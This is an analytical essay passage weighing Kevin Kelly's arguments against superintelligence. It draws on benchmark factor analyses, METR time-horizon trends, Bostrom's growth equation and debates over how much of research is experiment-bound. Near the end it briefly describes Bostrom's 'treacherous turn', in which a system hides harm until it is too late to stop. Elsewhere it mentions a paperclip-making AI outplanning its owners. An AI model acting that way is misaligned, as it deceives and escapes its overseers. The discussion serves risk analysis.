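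Hoel had pointed to savants, who are brilliant at one thing and impaired at others, as evidence that abilities compete. Kaura answered that in most people abilities go together. The test data support Kaura. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, and that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

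Hoel also expected specialist AIs to outcompete a generalist. Kaura replied that somebody has to make sense of all the specialists' results, and that people are bad at this and so will build a general machine to do it as soon as they can.

This shows that brains are poor evidence about the limits for machines, but not where those limits are. A commenter on Kaura's post argued, in partial support of Kelly, that if a mind has to be a big collection of specialised parts, engineers will improve it part by part, and no single AI is likely to leap ahead of the rest. The commenter granted that such machines would still overtake people, but more slowly.

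### Strange minds and risk

Kelly saw the variety of minds as a reason for calm. Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe in that variety just as firmly but reach a less reassuring conclusion.

They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. No single number can measure general intelligence, because nobody can list all possible goals and environments and weight them without being arbitrary. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within one domain. They think this is much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at virtually everything. All of these claims are consistent with Kelly's position.

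But if minds don't sit on a scale, a ridiculous mistake can't show that a machine sits low on it. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and make an image classifier mislabel it. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifier understands nothing. People fall for optical illusions, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. (They are just as strict with enthusiasts: a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine is good at anything else.)

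Their warning about safety, which they credit to the philosopher Susan Schneider, follows from this. Anyone who waits for AI to become roughly humanlike before worrying about AI that goes further may be waiting for a stage that never comes. Machine A is never the person's equal in any ordinary sense, because it is always worse at pictures but still plans better than its owners. If it were the paperclip maker, it could make up for that weakness by renting another program to look at the pictures.

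They are less convincing on the human evidence. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that people's skills correlate poorly, but most test data don't show this. They also concede, in effect, that a single scale is a poor measure only to the extent that skills correlate weakly. Several groups have now measured those correlations in machines.

### Do machines' abilities rise together?

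The usual method is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for a large table of scores. If the same models come top on every test, one number per model predicts most of the table. In principal component analysis, a closely related method, if every pair of K tests has correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. This share is 100 per cent when r is 1 and 1/K when r is 0.

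In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied both techniques to scores from July 2026 on twelve tests, including academic questions, coding and simulated office work. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on every test, the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation, close to the 81 per cent that the formula gives. Newer models are better at everything, which explains part of this pattern. Adjusting for release date cut the main factor's share of the common variation by about 15 points, from 74.5 per cent.

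One number did not capture everything, however. When Zhu hid each test in turn and predicted its scores from the others, three factors predicted slightly better than one with the best-fitting methods, but worse with some others. Creativity may be a further dimension. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a common factor in the creativity scores of 83 models, and it remained after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

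Factor analysis does not always find a single dimension, at least when the tests measure habits rather than abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it took three factors to describe results on eight safety tests, and that a model's truthfulness was almost unrelated to how readily it refused requests.

Krakauer found that one component's share of the variation in scores on four tests fell from 92 per cent to 64 per cent when models trained to reason at length arrived in late 2024. This drop would support Kelly's view, but the second figure comes from only four models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a share of 75 per cent for 156 models, but it uses the same leaderboard as Zhu, so the two results are not independent. Older results were more mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*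 (2026) describes one study of 29 models that found three factors and a later one that found a general factor accounting for 65.6 per cent of the variation.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 tests into one score per model, is weaker evidence for a single scale of intelligence than it appears. Zhu notes that a similar earlier scale, built from 38 tests, assumes a single dimension.

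These findings count against Kelly's second counterclaim. If machines could gain one ability only by giving up some of another, some of those correlations should be negative, and in Zhu's data none are. However, growing budgets could be hiding a trade-off that would appear between models of the same size and date. The findings are weaker evidence on the first counterclaim, because the studies compare machines only with other machines and would miss a weakness that every model shares. Zhu's main analysis also left out the only test with pictures, because too few models had taken it.

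### General models with poor eyesight

Kelly's 2014 forecast that 99 per cent of AI would be narrow specialists describes the products better than the models behind them. Clark (2026), in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, lists a pass in the bar exam, a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad and the discovery of unknown flaws in software, and points out that they all stem from one underlying technology. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells it.) A legal assistant may do nothing but law, but it often runs on a general model. Nobody can check the percentage, and many narrow systems, such as spam filters, are still in use. Kelly expected specialists because he thought they would do better work than a generalist, and that reasoning has held up poorly in coding and mathematics.

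General models are still very uneven. Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The team chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising, so the exam is meant to find weak spots. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

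Other tests have found the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent failures on its 2,876 visual questions, which ordinary people can reliably answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examines 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition, and attributes 53 per cent to perception and 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80 per cent of those models failed for the same reason, a kind of shared weakness that a factor study would miss.

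The best current models are therefore more like Machine A than Machine B. Kelly was right to expect this, and Felten also expected it, as a stage that might last quite a while. This is weak reassurance, because a model that miscounts mugs can still find flaws in software.

### "We don't know that either"

Kelly has since become less sure. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, published in August 2026, Kelly (2026) listed things nobody knows about intelligence, including what it is, how to measure it and what would produce more of it. He asked whether it has "one dimension or many" and answered, "We don't know that either." In 2017 his first counterclaim had been that intelligence is not a single dimension. He thought the evidence favoured this, but allowed that he could be wrong and that somebody might discover a universal measure. If the number of dimensions is unknown, he can no longer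 use that counterclaim to show that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

Kelly still expects people to build thousands of kinds of mind, but he now draws a different conclusion from how little we understand intelligence. In 2017 he treated the lack of any measure of intelligence as a reason to doubt that machines were on course to surpass us. In 2026 he called the lack of a theory of intelligence "a problem", because without one nobody can predict what AI will do. He compared today's AI developers to the engineers who spent decades building inefficient steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat, and described developers' attempts to give AI good values as unscientific trial and error. He now thinks there is a good chance they will need a theory of intelligence to do this properly.

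## The 2017 essay on limits, speed and the power of thought

The essay's other three counterclaims are narrower and concern what a mind has to be made of, how far and how fast intelligence can grow, and how much anyone can achieve just by thinking. Kelly could be right about all three even if he were unsure what intelligence is.

### Tissue and silicon

In his third counterclaim, Kelly responds to people who expect engineers to run human minds on computer chips. They rely on the Church-Turing thesis, which implies that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given unlimited memory and time, but real computers have limited amounts of both. Kelly concluded in The Technium that two very different machines can't think alike in real time, so a really humanlike mind would need humanlike wet tissue. He argued that growing this tissue would be expensive, and that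 the closer it came to a brain, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead, which takes nine months.

Kelly moves too quickly from "different" to "too slow". Suppose a chip needs s steps to imitate one step of a brain, but takes its steps f times faster. The chip keeps up if f is at least s, and Kelly estimated neither number. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier post of his, says that neurons fire about 200 times a second and chips 2 billion times, which would make f ten million. But that doesn't settle whether a chip can keep up, because a brain has up to 100 billion neurons working at once and a chip has to divide its steps among them.

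The answer matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to upload their mind, but much less to Bostrom's argument. Copying a brain is only one of the routes to superintelligence he considers, and the paperclip maker only has to predict and plan. Kelly himself pointed out that aeroplanes fly in an "alien" way, with propellers and a fixed wing, yet they fly faster than birds.

One example from AI is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying any human games and ended up far better than any person. Yudkowsky used it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet that called an intelligence explosion impossible. If Kelly is right that silicon minds will be unlike ours, their owners will also find it harder to predict what they will do.

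### Finite, but how far away?

Kelly's fourth counterclaim has two parts. He claimed that intelligence has a limit, as temperature and speed do, and then asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

Kelly may well be right that intelligence has a limit, but that is no reason to think people are near it. The speed of light is also a limit, and it is about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Yudkowsky calls this mistake "bounded, therefore harmless", and points out that a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite. In Go, at least, people turned out to be nowhere near the maximum.

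The other half of the counterclaim is about speed. Kelly accepted that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, but he found no evidence that its intelligence was doubling at regular intervals. When he asked Ray Kurzweil for some, Kurzweil replied that AI improves level by level, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. Because those inputs do grow exponentially, the levels arrive at a steady pace.

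Kelly reasonably took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion. But steady progress can also take AI past the human level, and Kurzweil added that AI was "not that many levels away" from what the human neocortex can do and that his date of 2029 still looked comfortable.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's account of the speed is more precise:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

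Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by a given amount. Once a machine does most of the research on itself, the effort grows with its own ability, I. If the effort is proportional to I, how I grows over time depends on how recalcitrance changes.

Suppose three machines start at I = 1 and improve at the same initial speed, chosen so that the first machine doubles every year:

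| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Kind of growth | Ability after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Proportional to I | Exponential | 1,024 |
| Proportional to I | Constant | Linear | 7.9 |
| Proportional to I² | Proportional to 1/I | Ever slower, like a square root | 3.9 |

All three machines improve themselves, but only the first produces an intelligence explosion, so self-improvement alone doesn't establish Good's conclusion. It doesn't establish Kelly's either, since even the third machine never stops improving.

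Bostrom also considers a case where recalcitrance is inversely proportional to ability. Ability then goes to infinity in a finite time, 18 months in his example. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Bostrom misread the history behind this assumption. Bostrom supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but keeping up Moore's law took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and points out that a cleverer angler would still be left with the harder ones.

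This is a strong objection to Bostrom's extreme case, but it doesn't settle which row of the table AI belongs in, partly because the answer depends on the units. Thorstad cites a survey of five fields, including chess, Go and weather forecasting, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. But the gains in chess and Go are measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds grow exponentially. Kelly complained that nobody had a measure of intelligence, but without one he couldn't show that it was growing slowly.

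### Outputs that double

Researchers have since found outputs that do double. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the "time horizon". Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that by November 2026 it had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

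This is the sort of curve Kelly asked for, though the figures are rough. Cotra puts one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because long tasks are scarce. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly changed the doubling time.

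Fithian (2026) points out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Doublings of the time horizon are therefore not equal gains in ability.

Performance at work is also much less impressive than the trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI. For the start of September, the projected horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the projections. Part of the gap probably arises because METR needs tasks with a clear pass mark, which everyday research often lacks.

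OpenAI's November report on its own research gives success rates instead. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the agents' success rate doubled to 46 per cent between March and October, but a rate of 46 per cent can double only once more. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

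Kelly's statement that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth is therefore out of date. But none of these metrics measures intelligence, and none shows that recalcitrance is constant, because spending on AI was also growing very fast. If effort quadrupled every time the horizon doubled, for example, recalcitrance would be rising in proportion to ability, as in the second row of the table.

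### Thinkism from 2008 to 2017

The fifth counterclaim is the oldest, dating from *Thinkism*, an essay Kelly published on The Technium in late 2008. Thinkism is his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He was more open to the idea of superintelligence then than in 2017. He saw nothing in the universe to prevent a machine as smart as people, thought a smarter one was probably possible too, and bet that Google would build it, quite possibly well before 2045.

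Kelly argued that a machine smarter than people would change little at first. He imagined one appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and wrote, "What happens the next day? Answer: not much." Believers in the singularity had described a machine that solves protein folding in a few hours, orders custom proteins by email and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly replied that nobody can find out how a cell ages just by reading everything written about cells. Somebody has to do experiments, and cellular processes take time. He argued that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

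*Think Twice* replied that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, on a smaller scale and many at a time, and above all could choose better ones. One machine already tested 1,536 compounds at once. The reply also gave historical examples in which people had the materials but lacked the idea. People made lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to discover cells, and the ancient Egyptians could have built a hot-air balloon but apparently never thought of it.

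Kelly repeated much of the post in the 2017 essay and added two arguments. First, simulations run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so somebody still has to check them against reality in real time. Second, thinking alone can't produce a better mind, because that also takes data and trial and error. If so, thinkism is wrong about the intelligence explosion as well as about cancer.

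Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet that December applies equally to Kelly's argument. Everyone agrees that learning about the world takes some experience, but it doesn't follow that it takes a lot, or thirty years rather than three days.

### How much of the work is waiting?

If w is the share of a project's time that thinking can't shorten, then making thinking k times faster makes the whole project 1/(w + (1 − w)/k) times faster, which can never exceed 1/w. Thorstad gives an example in which only nine-tenths of the work can speed up, so the limit is a factor of ten. The disagreement between Kelly and his critics is mostly about w, which varies a lot from field to field.

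Kelly's objection is weakest in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it quickly. These checks also help with training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns a reward for each right answer, has driven AI's gains in mathematics and coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

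Protein folding, part of the scenario Kelly mocked in 2008, is mixed evidence for his argument. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape by learning from existing data, which Kelly had doubted would be enough for problems in biology. But those data were structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Drug trials are Kelly's strongest example. If doctors want to know whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years, they have to wait five years, and enrolling more patients doesn't shorten the wait. Drug research was also becoming less productive before modern AI. Thorstad notes that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, although researchers knew far more by then.

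But an AI that can't shorten a trial may still reduce the number of trials needed to find a working drug. If nine in ten drugs fail, a system that chose candidates well enough for two in ten to succeed would double the number of working drugs from the same number of trials. Kelly would be right that there would be no cure the next day, but patients ten years later would still be much better off.

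### AI that does AI research

AI research, the field that matters for the intelligence explosion, lies somewhere in between. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they need a lot of time on scarce chips. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress fifty times faster. By the formula above, that implies w is about 2 per cent. If researchers spend half their time waiting for results, thinking faster can at most double their pace.

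Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in what its agents do. According to Newsroom America, a METR study suggested that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, but outsiders can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

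Better thinking might also shorten the wait for results, as *Think Twice* argued about laboratories. A model that chose experiments well would need fewer of them, so intelligence could replace some of the trial and error that Kelly considered necessary.

But models still fall short of people on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to use for work like choosing a new research direction, because success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

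### Like an asteroid strike?

Kelly put the chance of superintelligence at "greater than zero" and accepted that his claims could be wrong. He also agreed with OpenAI and others that engineers should work on friendly AI and on giving machines values that match ours. But he compared an AI takeover to an asteroid strike, arguing that it makes sense to support the B612 Foundation, which works on protecting the Earth from asteroids, but not to plan cities around the risk.

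The comparison assumes that the probability is tiny. Astronomers can support that claim about asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, whereas Kelly relied on his five counterclaims. If astronomers announced a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic strike within ten years, it would dominate governments' plans. Some people who build AI give far higher figures for the risk from AI. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction this decade above 10 per cent. Gilman suspects that the number was a guess, which it may have been, but Kelly's "highly unlikely" was also a guess.

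Unlike the risk of an asteroid strike, which city planning cannot change, the danger from AI depends on what people build and how carefully they build it, so policy can change the odds.

Thorstad gives Kelly some better support. If growth is gradual, one machine is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else, and people have more time to react. Anyone who gives up the idea of an intelligence explosion but still predicts catastrophe therefore has to explain how a less dominant machine would cause one.

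Kelly argued again for gradual growth in The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted the following August, saying it still held up. "We have time," he wrote, because only AI's inputs were growing exponentially. METR published its doubling curve after he wrote the memo but before he posted it. His argument about adoption was better. He thought organisations would need five to ten years to absorb even the AI that already existed, just as factories had to reorganise before electricity did them much good.

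Kelly also wanted policy to respond to actual harms rather than imagined ones, and he thought AI had done almost no harm so far. That approach is sensible for harms that start small, such as lost jobs, but it doesn't help against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system does no harm until it is too late to stop it.

In September 2026 Kelly told Gilman that talk of AI bringing either heaven or extinction "seems kind of silly to me". He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects things to get slightly better while each improvement creates new problems. He also said that people can recognise a singularity only afterwards, as with language, which prehistoric people did not notice at the time. Every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before take-off, he said, so the AI singularity will always seem to be about to happen.

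Kelly is right about the curve, but this makes it harder to believe that people have time to correct problems with AI. In 2014 he expected them to notice problems and correct them as they arose. If nobody can recognise a singularity until it is over, people may not know when to start correcting the problems it brings.
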